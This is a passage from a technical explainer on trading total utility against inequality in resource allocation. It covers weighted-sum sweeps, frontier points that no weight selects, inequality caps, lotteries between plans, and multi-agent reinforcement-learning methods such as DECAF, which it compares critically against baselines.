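If λ is positive and the solver is exact, every point that a sweep returns is on the frontier, because a dominating point would have a higher score. Hugh Everett proved a closely related result in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). If an allocation $x$ maximises $T - \lambda I$, it also has the largest total among all allocations with no more inequality than $x$. For any such allocation $y$,

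$$T(y) \;\le\; T(x) - \lambda\,[\,I(x) - I(y)\,] \;\le\; T(x).$$

The first inequality holds because $x$ has the best score, and the second because $y$ has no more inequality. The argument does not require a divisible resource or smooth functions. Everett called the method "fail-safe" for this reason, but warned that some problems have solutions it cannot find.

### Raising the weight never raises inequality

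Take two weights $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$ with optimal solutions $(T_1, I_1)$ and $(T_2, I_2)$. At its own weight, each solution scores at least as high as the other:

$$T_1 - \lambda_1 I_1 \ge T_2 - \lambda_1 I_2, \qquad T_2 - \lambda_2 I_2 \ge T_1 - \lambda_2 I_1.$$

When we add the two inequalities, the totals cancel and leave

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(I_1 - I_2) \ge 0,$$

so $I_2 \le I_1$. The first inequality then gives $T_1 - T_2 \ge \lambda_1 (I_1 - I_2) \ge 0$, so the total never rises either. If the two solutions differ in inequality, we can also rearrange the pair to get

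$$\lambda_1 \;\le\; \frac{T_1 - T_2}{I_1 - I_2} \;\le\; \lambda_2.$$

The exchange rate between two solutions therefore always lies between their weights.

The proof works for any inequality measure and any feasible set, provided that both stay the same while λ changes. It does not carry over to α-fairness, where raising α changes the measure itself. It also assumes that the solver finds an exact optimum, which is often unrealistic for large problems. If the solver stops within ε of the best score, the same addition gives only

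$$I_2 \le I_1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}.$$

With a solver tolerance of 0.1 and weights 0.05 apart, inequality could rise by as much as 4 from one weight to the next. This bound gets looser as the weights get closer together, so a fine sweep with an imprecise solver can produce a zigzag curve.

When utilities are estimated, the solver reduces predicted inequality, but actual inequality may increase. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) study decisions in lending, hiring and medicine. They select undominated policies on training data but recompute the trade-offs on separate test data, because a policy that is undominated on the training data may be dominated on the test data.

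The proof can also fail when a planner decides one period at a time and today's allocation affects tomorrow's options. Suppose the first period offers option A, with a total of 10 and a gap of 4, and option B, with a total of 9 and no gap. Choosing A leads to no gap in the second period, while choosing B leads to a gap of 6. A planner who optimises each period separately chooses A if λ is below 1/4 and B if it is above, so raising λ past 1/4 raises the combined gap from 4 to 6. The proof would apply again if the planner optimised both periods together and penalised the combined gap.

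### Frontier points that no weight selects

Suppose a planner has to choose one of three indivisible plans:

| Plan | Utilities (A, B) | Total | Gap | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1/3 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | (20, 0) | 20 | 20 | 18 | 13.33 | 4 |
| Middle | (15, 1) | 16 | 14 | 14.6 | 11.33 | 4.8 |
| Near-equal | (8, 6) | 14 | 2 | 13.8 | 13.33 | 12.4 |

Neither of the other plans dominates the middle one, since the unequal plan has a larger gap and the near-equal plan has a smaller total, but no weight selects the middle plan. It scores at least as high as the unequal plan only when $16 - 14\lambda \ge 20 - 20\lambda$, or λ ≥ 2/3. It scores at least as high as the near-equal plan only when $16 - 14\lambda \ge 14 - 2\lambda$, or λ ≤ 1/6. A sweep therefore switches directly from the unequal plan to the near-equal one at λ = 1/3, no matter how many weights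 the analyst tries.

The sweep misses the middle plan because the first move toward equality gives up more of the total per unit of gap closed than the second. Moving from the unequal plan to the middle one lowers the total by 4 and the gap by 6, a loss of 0.67 per unit of gap. Moving on to the near-equal plan lowers the total by 2 and the gap by 12, a loss of 0.17 per unit. Any fairness weight high enough to justify the first move also justifies the second, so no fixed weight makes it best to stop in the middle. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* (1968) shows more generally that, when every decision is yes or no, Everett's method can find an optimal solution only if that solution is an extreme point, or corner, of the associated convex set.

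Some points are supported but still hard to find. If the ten units of the two-group example are indivisible and the planner may leave some unused, the frontier of total and gap has nine points:

| Gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The first three of the nine points lie on a line of slope 1 and the last seven on a line of slope 1/3, so every point is optimal for some weight. But the six points that are not corners are optimal only when the weight is exactly 1 or 1/3, where they tie with others. A sweep that misses these two weights returns only the three corners, which have gaps of 0, 2 and 20.

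### When every point is supported

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, argue geometrically that weighted sums reach every part of the frontier only when it is convex. When we maximise a total and minimise an inequality, this means that the frontier must never dip below a straight line between two of its points. Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, state that in a convex problem, every efficient solution is optimal for some choice of weights. This guarantee covers an allocation problem if the set of achievable utilities is convex and the inequality measure is a convex function, such as the gap or the variance.

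The Gini coefficient is not convex, and this is enough to cause trouble even when the resource is perfectly divisible. In the two-group example, the frontier of total and Gini coefficient $G$ is

$$T = \frac{20}{1.5 - G}.$$

This curve sags below the straight line between its ends. Halfway along, at $G = 0.25$, the total is 16, while the line is at 16.67. All the divisions between equality and "everything to A" are therefore unsupported when the Gini coefficient is the penalty.

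Discrete choices do not always create unsupported points. In *Representation in District-Based Elections*, Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026) study how to assign a state's district seats to two parties. They want each district to be represented by the party its voters prefer, and each party's share of seats to match its share of the statewide vote. Local misrepresentation is the number of voters whose district goes to the party they did not vote for, measured in units of one district's population. Statewide misrepresentation is the gap between the number of seats a party gets and the number proportional to its vote. A rule assigns seats to minimise $(1-w)$ times local misrepresentation plus $w$ times statewide misrepresentation.

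Suppose a party has 48%, 45%, 40%, 38%, 35%, 34%, 31% and 29% of the vote in eight equally large districts. It wins none of them under first-past-the-post, although its votes add up to the equivalent of three districts. Giving it a district where its share is $p$ adds $1 - 2p$ to local misrepresentation, because the other party's voters lose their representative and its own voters gain one. The cheapest way to give it seats is to start with its strongest districts:

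| Seats | Local misrepresentation | Statewide misrepresentation | Extra local cost of the last seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 | – |
| 1 | 3.04 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3.34 | 0 | 0.20 |

Each seat brings the delegation one step closer to proportionality but requires a larger sacrifice than the previous one. With $\varphi = w/(1-w)$ as the relative weight on statewide misrepresentation, the first seat is worthwhile when φ is above 0.04, the second above 0.10 and the third above 0.20. Each of the four allocations is therefore optimal for its own range of weights. Aybas and colleagues prove that this holds for every vote profile in their model. The three plans fail because their sacrifices come in the opposite order, with the larger one first.

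Aybas and colleagues also use the sweep to measure the largest weight at which the first-past-the-post result is still optimal, which is φ = 0.04 here, or $w$ = 0.038. In US House elections from 2002 to 2024, this weight was generally lower for maps enacted by single-party legislatures than for maps drawn by courts, by nonpartisan bodies or under split control.

### Even weights, uneven points

Das and Dennis also showed that evenly spaced weights do not generally give evenly spaced points. Each weight fixes the slope of the frontier at its solution, so the distance between two solutions depends on how sharply the frontier bends between them. A small change in λ moves the solution a long way where the frontier is almost straight, while many different weights give nearly the same allocation where it bends sharply.

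In the two-group example with the variance penalty, evenly spaced values of λ cluster the solutions, much as evenly spaced values of β do. When λ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the first step cuts the gap from 20 to 6.67, and the remaining nine weights all give gaps between 3.33 and 0.67.

A logarithmic grid, in which each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before, works better here. Doubling from 1/30, where the solution first changes, gives gaps of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The range of the grid can be chosen from the two ends of the frontier. Ties are broken by lower inequality at the end with the largest total, and by higher total at the most equal end. The slope $\lambda_0$ of the line between the two ends is the factor that normalising both terms introduces, so it adjusts to the units of utility. A grid from $\lambda_0/100$ to $100\lambda_0$ is a reasonable start.

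Bisection uses the solutions themselves to choose the next weight:

1. Take two neighbouring solutions and set λ to the slope of the line between them, so that they tie.
2. Solve the problem at this weight.
3. If the new solution scores higher than the tied pair, add it to the curve and repeat the procedure on each side of it.
4. If it doesn't, stop searching between the pair, because no weight can give a point above the line between them.

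For the ten indivisible units, one end has a gap of 0 and a total of 12, and the other has a gap of 20 and a total of 20. The slope between them is 0.4, and solving at λ = 0.4 finds the point with a gap of 2 and a total of 14. Two more solves, at λ = 1 and λ = 1/3, find nothing better, so the search ends. Finding the three corners takes five solves, including one for each end.

For the three plans, the procedure stops after one solve at λ = 1/3. This proves that the jump in the curve is real, whereas a jump found with a grid could appear only because the weights are too far apart. It also shows that any unsupported points must lie below the line between the two solutions, with a total above 14 and a gap below 20.

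### Capping inequality instead of pricing it

The constraint method looks for points in that region. It replaces the penalty with a limit:

$$\max\; T \quad\text{subject to}\quad I \le c.$$

A cap of 14 rules out the unequal plan, and the middle plan has the larger total of the remaining two. The method finds the middle plan whatever the shape of the frontier, because a cap only rules allocations in or out. The cap is also easier to interpret than a weight, since it is in the same units as the inequality measure.

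For a discrete problem, lowering the cap in steps can find the whole frontier. The first solve has no cap and finds the largest total. If several allocations share that total, a second solve finds the one with the least inequality, since the first may have returned a dominated one. The next round sets the cap just below the inequality of that solution, and the process repeats until no allocation satisfies the cap. For the three plans, if the gaps are whole numbers, the caps are 19, 13 and 1. The first two give the middle and near-equal plans, and no plan satisfies the third.

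Evenly spaced caps, like evenly spaced weights, do not guarantee evenly spaced points, although *Multiobjective Optimization* notes that the spacing is usually much more even than with weights. The chapter also describes normal boundary intersection, a method designed for even spacing. The method draws a line between the two ends of the frontier, marks evenly spaced points on it, and looks for the farthest feasible outcome at a right angle to the line from each mark. Each search is harder to set up than a capped problem, and for some unusual frontiers the search direction misses the frontier altogether.

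A cap can also make the problem harder to solve than a penalty does. Suppose an air traffic regulator penalises the sum of the daily gaps between airlines over a year, and one day's schedule doesn't affect the next. With a fixed λ, the regulator can solve each day separately. A cap on the yearly sum links all 365 days, because a larger gap on one day leaves less of the cap for the others.

A sweep and a cap find the same points wherever the frontier is smooth and has no sag. Solvers for constrained problems often report a multiplier, or shadow price, for the cap. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* explains that this multiplier is both the slope of the supporting line and the rate at which the best value changes as the cap moves. In the two-group example, capping the variance at 11.1 gives a total of 15.56 and a multiplier of 0.1, which is also the λ at which a sweep finds this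 point. The middle plan has no such multiplier because no supporting line passes through it.

### Listing every efficient allocation

Some problems have enough structure that we can list every efficient allocation. *Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders* (Hosseini, Narang and Wąs, 2023) does this for delivery workers who divide a set of addresses on a tree-shaped road network with a common hub. A worker's workload is the number of road segments needed to reach all the assigned addresses, so here a lower total is better.

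Their algorithm recursively treats each branch leaving the hub as a smaller delivery problem, lists that branch's efficient allocations, and combines the lists in every possible way. After each combination, it discards any allocation that another one matches or beats for every worker. For a fixed number of workers, the running time is polynomial in the number of addresses, but the degree of the polynomial increases with each additional worker.

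The algorithm compares the workers' individual costs rather than total cost and inequality. In an example with seven addresses and two workers, Hosseini and colleagues find three efficient pairs of costs: (5, 3), (6, 1) and (7, 0). The costs could also be (5, 5), which removes the inequality by levelling down, since the second worker drives further to serve an address that the first one passes anyway. A sweep over total cost and inequality would select this allocation if the weight on inequality were high enough, whereas the algorithm discards it.

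Hosseini and colleagues generated 1,000 random trees for each setting, computed all the efficient allocations, and plotted total cost against the largest difference between two workers' costs. For two workers and trees of size 400, the total cost changed little for differences between 0 and about 250, but much more steeply for larger ones. They conclude that partial fairness is usually not worth aiming for in this case, because the total cost of complete fairness is only slightly higher.

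With three workers, the total cost rose sharply when the difference fell to about half the size of the tree (55 to 60 for trees of size 100, and 210 to 240 for size 400). The paper's explanation is that two workers can share the job until the difference falls to about half. Reducing it further requires a third worker, who has to travel roads that the others already cover. With four workers there were two sharp rises, one for each additional worker.

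Such a jump is likely to produce unsupported points. If the efficiency loss rises steeply and then levels off, the first allocations after the jump lose a lot of efficiency but are only slightly more equal. A sweep would tend to skip them and select a much more equal allocation that loses little additional efficiency.

### Lotteries between plans

Randomisation can fill some of the gaps in a frontier. Suppose the planner chooses the unequal plan with probability 2/3 and the near-equal plan with probability 1/3. The expected utilities are

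$$\tfrac{2}{3}(20, 0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(8, 6) = (16, 2),$$

with a total of 18 and a gap of 14. The middle plan has the same gap but a total of only 16, and both groups expect more from the lottery than the 15 and 1 that the middle plan gives them.

The gap of 14 is between expected outcomes. Once the planner has drawn the lot, the actual gap is 20 or 2. This difference matters even more when the plans favour different groups. Giving all ten divisible units to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3 gives both groups an expected utility of 6.67, so the expected gap is zero. But one group always gets nothing, and the actual gap averages 13.33. Whether this lottery is fair depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or what they receive.

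Gupta and colleagues ask when randomised policies improve the frontier. They replace total outcome with the decision-maker's own utility, such as a lender's profit, and measure fairness by a function $R$ of the groups' expected utilities. $R$ is either convex and minimised, like the gap, or concave and maximised, like the minimum utility. They prove that randomised policies strictly expand the frontier if and only if the frontier of deterministic policies violates the curvature that $R$ implies. For the gap, a violation is a sag of the kind that leaves the middle plan unsupported.

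The proof starts from a lottery that uses policy 1 with probability $p$ and policy 2 otherwise. The decision-maker's expected utility is exactly the weighted average of the two policies' utilities. The groups' utility vectors $u^1$ and $u^2$ average in the same way, and for a convex $R$,

$$R\big(p\,u^1 + (1-p)\,u^2\big) \;\le\; p\,R(u^1) + (1-p)\,R(u^2).$$

The lottery is therefore at least as good as the corresponding point on the straight line between the two policies. If a deterministic policy lies on the worse side of that line, some lottery beats it. This proves the "if" half of the theorem.

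The "only if" half does not follow, because the inequality allows a lottery to be strictly better than the line. For example, suppose the decision-maker's utility is the total and two plans have utilities (8, 6) and (6, 8). Both plans have a total of 14 and a gap of 2, so the deterministic frontier is a single point, which cannot violate any curvature condition. A fair coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (7, 7), which keeps the total at 14, removes the gap and raises the minimum from 6 to 7. When there are two groups and inequity is measured by the gap, the theorem holds as stated if the same group is ahead in every plan, because the inequality is then an equality.

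Gupta and colleagues derive conditions for when to expect an improvement from randomisation. The gap frontier should improve if the decision-maker gains much more from a good decision than it loses from a bad one. For the minimum utility, the decision-maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. Their argument for these conditions is looser than the theorem's because they assert, but do not derive, that a strong asymmetry makes the exchange rate vary irregularly. Their experiment on synthetic credit data agrees with the conditions. Randomisation did not improve the gap frontier when the gain was no larger than the loss, and the improvement grew as the gain increased relative to the loss.

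The randomised policies in these experiments also differ from the lotteries in the proof. A lottery between two score cut-offs accepts everyone above the higher one, nobody below the lower one, and those in between with a fixed probability. The tested policies instead accept people with a probability that rises smoothly with their score, so they may not reach every trade-off that a lottery could.

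When the same decision recurs, a planner can replace the lottery with a rota. Using the unequal plan in two rounds out of three and the near-equal plan in the third gives average utilities of exactly (16, 2), provided that the groups stay the same and averaging over rounds is acceptable. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022), in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, apply this idea to search engines, where the items at the top of a list get most of the attention. Showing different rankings for the same query can bring each item's average attention closer to what it merits.

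The average exposures achievable by mixing rankings form a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are the exposures from single rankings. Kletti and colleagues use the geometry of this shape to trace the whole frontier between usefulness and unfairness without sweeping a weight, and express any point on the frontier as a mixture of at most $n$ rankings of $n$ items. They then deliver the rankings in a fixed, evenly spread order, which keeps the actual proportions close to the intended ones even after few queries. Drawing the rankings at random would give the right proportions only in the long run.

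## Sweeping the weight when the allocation policy is learned

In the examples so far, the planner knew every utility and could solve for the best allocation at each weight. In problems such as ride matching, each assignment changes which options are available later, and nobody knows its long-run benefit in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program estimates this benefit by trying actions, observing numerical rewards, and learning how much future reward each action tends to bring. This makes a sweep harder because each weight may need its own training run, and two runs with the same weight can end in different policies.

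### Local estimates and central allocation

In DECAF, Kumar and Yeoh's framework for agents under a central controller, each time step has four stages:

1. Each agent observes its surroundings and estimates a value for every action open to it. The value is the total reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less.
2. The agents send these estimates to the controller.
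3. An integer program gives each agent one action, choosing the combination with the largest sum of estimates that respects the resource limits.
4. The agents carry out their actions and receive rewards, and new resources may appear.

Local evaluation keeps the learning problem small. Ten agents with four options each have about a million joint actions, but the learner has to estimate only forty individual values. Since the integer program enforces the limits, a bad estimate can lead to a poor allocation but never an infeasible one.

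The objective is a convex combination of total utility and fairness with weight β, measured at the end of an episode of 100 or 200 steps. In the main experiments, fairness is the negative of the variance of the agents' utilities.

### Turning variance into a reward

Variance describes the whole group, but each agent needs a reward of its own at every step. Let $z_i^t$ be the utility that agent $i$ has accumulated by step $t$, and $\bar z_t$ the average over the $n$ agents. The fairness reward is

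$$r_{f,i} = \frac{1}{n}\Big[(z_i^t-\bar z_t)^2 - (z_i^{t+1}-\bar z_{t+1})^2\Big].$$

An agent receives a positive reward if it ends the step closer to the average than it began. The agents' rewards add up to the fall in variance during the step. Over an episode, the intermediate variances cancel, so the undiscounted sum of rewards is the starting variance minus the final one.

Suppose three agents have utilities of 6, 3 and 0, and the last one receives 3 units. The average rises from 3 to 4 and the variance falls from 6 to 2. The agents' rewards are 1.67, −0.33 and 2.67, which add up to the fall of 4 in the variance. The middle agent's reward is negative although its utility has not changed, because the average has moved away from it. Splitting the reward equally would give each agent 1.33, and the agents would learn less about who made the difference.

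Variance also causes a problem at the start of an episode, when every utility is zero and the allocation is perfectly equal. With four agents, the first unit of utility raises the variance from 0 to 0.1875. If β is above 0.84, that unit lowers the objective, even though the agents cannot reach an equal and better outcome without it. Kumar and Yeoh found that agents could learn to avoid useful actions for this reason, a learned form of levelling down. To prevent this, they start each episode with small random utilities and shrink past utilities by 0.5% per step in most environments. A unit received at the start of a 200-step episode then counts for only 0.37 at the end, so the variance used in training differs from the variance of the plain totals.

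### Three designs and the cost of a point

All three DECAF designs use the same integer program. They differ in what the agents learn and in when β enters.

In the joint design, each agent has one estimator. Its training target is the weighted reward now plus the discounted value $Q$ of the next allocation:

$$(1-\beta)\,r_u + \beta\, r_f + \gamma\, Q(\text{next}),$$

where $r_u$ is the utility reward and γ the discount factor. The weight is part of every reward the estimator learns from, so a new β requires a new model. Training one model took between 30 minutes and 2 hours on a single processor node. At 2 hours per model and five runs per weight, a curve with eleven weights takes 110 hours of computing.

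The split design trains one estimator for utility, $U$, and another for fairness, $F$, and combines them only when the controller allocates:

$$Q = (1-\beta)\,U + \beta F.$$

The planner can therefore change β after training. Running one episode took 2 to 5 seconds on a laptop, so fifty episodes at a new β take roughly two to four minutes. But the estimators $U$ and $F$ still predict the utility and fairness that will follow if the controller keeps allocating with the β used in training. When the planner changes β, these predictions no longer match how the controller allocates, and their error is likely to grow with the size of the change.

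The fair-only design keeps an existing utility model and trains only a fairness estimator to add to it. At β = 0 the system behaves exactly as it did before, which reassures an operator who trusts the existing model. But that model learned from situations that arise when the controller maximises utility. A high β leads to unfamiliar situations, where the model's estimates may be poor.

| Design | What has to be trained | Cost of one more β | Main weakness |
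|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | One estimator per β | A full training run | No change of β after training |
| Split | Two estimators, at one or a few values of β | A few minutes of evaluation | Estimates assume the old β |
| Fair-only | One fairness estimator | A few minutes of evaluation | Utility model unreliable at high β |

In the published version of the work, *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2026) recommend the split design in general, the joint design when the desired β is known in advance, and the fair-only design when the utility model is a black box. Their related method, GIFF, requires no fairness training because it adjusts existing utility estimates.

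### Results in five environments

Kumar and Yeoh tested the designs in five small simulated environments and trained five models for each design and weight:

- In BiasedDM, five agents compete for one resource per step. Agent 5 produces a utility of 1 from it, agent 4 produces 0.8, and so on down to 0.2. Fairness concerns the share of steps in which each agent gets the resource.
- In JobAlloc, four agents share one job for 100 steps. An agent can take the job only if it was free when the step began, so every handover wastes a step.
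- Job moves the same problem to a grid, where agents must also travel to the job and avoid each other.
- In Plant, five agents collect different combinations of resources, some much easier to complete than others.
- In Matthew, ten agents chase three resources. Each resource collected makes an agent larger and faster, and four agents start with an advantage.

The baselines were FEN, which Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu introduced in 2019, and SOTO, which Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues introduced in 2021. FEN learns when each agent should act greedily and when it should act fairly. SOTO trains agents on a welfare function, either α-fair or generalised Gini. The table gives average total utility, then variance, for one selected β per design.

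| Environment | β (joint, split, fair-only) | Joint | Split | Fair-only | FEN | SOTO (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedDM | 1, 0.999, 0.9995 | 58.31; 0.0007 | 63.65; 0.0033 | 63.38; 0.0022 | 59.95; 0.0014 | 60.24; 0.0015 |
| JobAlloc | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 96.28; 4.44 | 95.81; 2.54 | 96.00; 1.48 | 99.89; 1839.76 | 90.92; 421.93 |
| Job | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 88.43; 25.14 | 88.63; 13.38 | 61.68; 4.59 | 94.88; 1683.49 | 80.57; 242.30 |
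| Plant | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 101.72; 6.34 | 99.38; 6.75 | 94.89; 4.99 | 13.31; 41.64 | 43.84; 49.91 |
| Matthew | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 140.00; 26.95 | 108.10; 1.28 | 85.50; 5.17 | 47.39; 45.90 | 43.02; 3.32 |

JobAlloc is simple enough that learned results can be compared with exact solutions. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100 and the variance is 1,875. FEN comes close to this monopoly, with a total of 99.89 and a variance of 1,839.76. With three handovers, all four agents work and their utilities are (25, 24, 24, 24), for a total of 97 and a variance of 0.19. Wasting one more step gives each agent 24. The split design comes close to these more equal plans, with a variance of 2.54 and a total of 95.81, about 4% below the largest total.

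The split design also needed few models to cover the curve. In the Matthew environment, Kumar and Yeoh took three models trained at evenly spaced weights and, for every other weight, used the model trained at the closest one. The resulting curve nearly matched the one from training a separate model at every weight. Each model takes 2 hours to train, so three take 6 hours, compared with 22 hours for a model at each of eleven weights.

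As β rose, the variance began to fall before utility did, so the first improvements in equality reduced utility very little. In JobAlloc, a single handover that results in utilities of (50, 49, 0, 0) lowers the total by 1% and the variance by two-thirds. However, the variance exaggerates the early gains because it squares each agent's distance from the mean, and two agents still have nothing after that handover.

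### What the comparison supports

To fill the table, Kumar and Yeoh selected the model with the highest value of

$$0.1 \times \text{utility} - 0.9 \times \text{variance}.$$

This is the training objective with β = 0.9. In an exact sweep that included 0.9, the solution at that weight would by definition do at least as well as any other. But the selected weights range from 0.2 to 1.

In JobAlloc, an exact solver would return (25, 24, 24, 24) for every β from about 0.005 to 0.84. That plan scores 9.53 under the selection rule, close to the 9.6 for (24, 24, 24, 24), so small differences in training can determine which β the rule selects.

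BiasedDM is harder to explain. Giving everything to agent 5 yields a utility of 100 and a variance of 0.16, which scores 9.86, while the selected joint model scores 5.83. If the sweep found the allocation to agent 5, the rule cannot have selected the joint model from variances on the printed scale. Kumar and Yeoh plot this variance at 10,000 times its size, and a similar rescaling in the selection would explain the choice. That rescaling would also change the effective weight, as any change in the units of variance does.

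The Matthew results are similarly puzzling. The selected joint model scores −10.3 and the split model 9.7. Kumar and Yeoh describe the two designs' curves as similar, but a joint model with an outcome near the split model's would have scored far higher than the selected one. Without the results for every weight and run, the table is weak evidence about which β to use.

Kumar and Yeoh also report that their methods Pareto-dominate both baselines in all environments. This claim is about the curves and does not hold at every selected point. The split design dominates FEN only in Plant and Matthew. FEN has higher utility in JobAlloc and Job, and lower variance in BiasedDM. In Matthew, the joint model has more than three times SOTO's utility but about eight times its variance. Where the selected model does not dominate a baseline, another β on the same curve may.

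In Job, SOTO trained on α-fairness left every agent with zero utility, so the variance was also zero. No policy with positive variance can dominate this outcome. The selection rule scores it 0, above the joint design's −13.8 and the split design's −3.2, although both designs gave every agent a better result on average. Any objective that heavily penalizes variance has the same defect.

Neither baseline was trained to reduce variance, so comparing the methods on variance favours DECAF. Kumar and Yeoh also compared them on other measures, including SOTO's own objective. In JobAlloc, the split design reached a generalised Gini score of 43.41, against 29.62 for the version of SOTO trained on that score. DECAF's selected models also had higher Gini scores in Job, Plant and Matthew. The choice of measure therefore can't explain the whole advantage.

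FEN and SOTO assume that agents choose their own actions, so Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to a central allocator. One adaptation passes the agents' action probabilities to the integer program. Another lets agents choose in random order and blocks actions that are no longer feasible. The 2026 paper explains that agents in these methods learn from the consequences of their own choices, and a central allocator breaks the link between choice and consequence. The baselines received five times as many training steps, but the experiments still provide little evidence about how the methods would compare where agents act independently.

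DECAF's lead was also smaller with some other fairness functions. When Kumar and Yeoh trained it on α-fairness, SOTO was competitive in Job and JobAlloc, and some DECAF models did worse than the variance results suggested. They suspect that splitting the fairness reward equally among agents gave too little information about each agent's contribution.

The 2026 paper acknowledges that its environments are small and handcrafted. It also assumes that agents report their estimates truthfully. An agent that exaggerated the value of a resource could take it from others, and neither the fairness weight nor the integer program would detect the exaggeration.

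### A guarantee for one step

Kumar and Yeoh prove that in the split design, raising β never reduces the fairness gain of the next allocation. Their proof uses the same exchange argument that shows that inequality cannot rise in an exact sweep. The theorem assumes perfect estimates and a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate step counts.

Perfect estimates are a strong assumption even for one step. In the three-agent example, the middle agent's fairness reward is −0.33 if another agent receives the 3 units and 0 if no agent does. The middle agent has to report its estimate before the controller decides, so the estimate can't depend on which case occurs.

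A related theorem states that a large enough weight always selects the fairest next allocation. Let $U_f$ and $F_f$ be the utility and fairness gains of that allocation, $U_{\max}$ the largest available utility gain, and $F_2$ the second-largest fairness gain. In the penalty form, any weight

$$\lambda > \frac{U_{\max}-U_f}{F_f-F_2}$$

is sufficient. But the fairest next step can be a poor start to a fair episode. If all four agents in JobAlloc have equal utilities, the fairest next step is to leave the job empty, because any work would create a difference. Turn-taking requires the controller to accept more inequality now for a better division later, and the theorem does not cover this. The evidence that β works smoothly over whole episodes comes from the experiments.

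### Seventy models for one set of trade-offs

Retraining takes more computation when there is more than one fairness term. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (Jiang, El Husseini and colleagues, 2026) studies computing clusters where users arrive one at a time and request several resources, such as processors and memory. The allocator must decide without knowing later requests and cannot take resources back. A user's utility is the smallest fraction of their demand met for any resource.

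A neural network chooses what multiple of the demand each new user receives, up to the remaining supply. Its training penalises violations of three criteria:

- Sharing incentive: each user should do at least as well as with an equal share of every resource.
- Envy-freeness: no user should prefer another user's allocation.
- Dynamic Pareto optimality: after $k$ of $N$ users have arrived, the system should have allocated at least a fraction $k/N$ of some resource.

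A theorem by Ian Kash and colleagues shows that no mechanism can always satisfy both envy-freeness and dynamic Pareto optimality. Jiang and colleagues fix the weight on dynamic Pareto optimality at 1 and combine ten weights for sharing incentive with seven for envy-freeness, training a separate model for each of the 70 pairs. Because the penalties are differentiable, they can train the network by following gradients through the whole sequence of arrivals, without reinforcement learning. Each model needs only three passes through the data, which keeps training short.

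The main training objective contains no utility term. Jiang and colleagues use dynamic Pareto optimality as a substitute, because leaving resources idle violates it and also lowers utility. Across their models, the correlation between this violation and lost utility ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. They also prove a lower bound on utility, but it is weak. Even with zero violations, it guarantees an average utility of only $1/N$, or 0.1 with ten users, which an equal split would also provide.

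Adding utility to the objective changed the results little, but the utility weights tested were only 0.0001 to 0.01, so higher weights could still have a larger effect. Combining three utility weights with all 70 pairs would require 210 models.

On usage data from Alibaba and Microsoft Azure, the learned allocators achieved higher utility than established rules at similar levels of fairness. The 70 models offer fewer than 70 distinct trade-offs. On the Azure data, violations of sharing incentive and of envy-freeness had a correlation of about 0.9, so changing either weight often had a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so small effects of the weights are hard to distinguish from chance.

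Other researchers train a single model for many weights. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the network both the current state and the weights of a generalised Gini function, and vary the weights during training so that a user can enter new ones without retraining. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) uses a similar idea to estimate the curve of accuracy against fairness for classifiers, with confidence intervals. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, instead compute a small set of policies that contains an approximately optimal one for every welfare function in a family equivalent to α-fairness.

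### Learning the utilities under a fixed welfare function

A planner can also fix the welfare function first and learn only how much each person benefits. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) considers $k$ identical resources that arrive at every step for $n$ people. The planner chooses a probability $p_i$ of serving each person without knowing the average benefits $\mu_i$ in advance. The welfare function evaluates the expected utilities $\mu_i p_i$, so fairness concerns people's chances over repeated rounds.

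The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each person's benefit, which is their observed average plus a margin that shrinks as they are observed more often. It finds the selection probabilities that maximise welfare under these estimates, draws $k$ recipients, and updates their averages. The margin makes the algorithm more likely to select people with few observations, who may benefit more than their averages suggest.

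Pardeshi and colleagues measure the welfare lost to learning over $T$ steps, compared with using the best fixed probabilities. This loss, called regret, grows no faster than $n+\sqrt{nkT}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the welfare function. The square-root term implies that halving the average loss per step takes about four times as many steps.

In simulations with fifty people and five runs per setting, the loss depended on the fairness parameter. For one family, which ranks allocations as weighted α-fairness does, regret was close to zero at α = 1 and higher for smaller and larger α. At α = 1 there is nothing to learn about people's benefits, because the best probabilities depend only on the weights attached to people. Similarly, each group in the two-group example gets five units at α = 1 whatever its yield.

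A sweep over α after a fixed number of steps may therefore be almost exact at α = 1 and less accurate elsewhere. The size of this error is hard to judge from the regret figures because each α uses a different welfare function. Reusing the estimated benefits for another α would require less data, but the estimates may be less accurate for some people than for others. A planner who maximises total utility soon stops serving people who seem to benefit little, and so learns little more about them.

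### How training noise blurs a frontier

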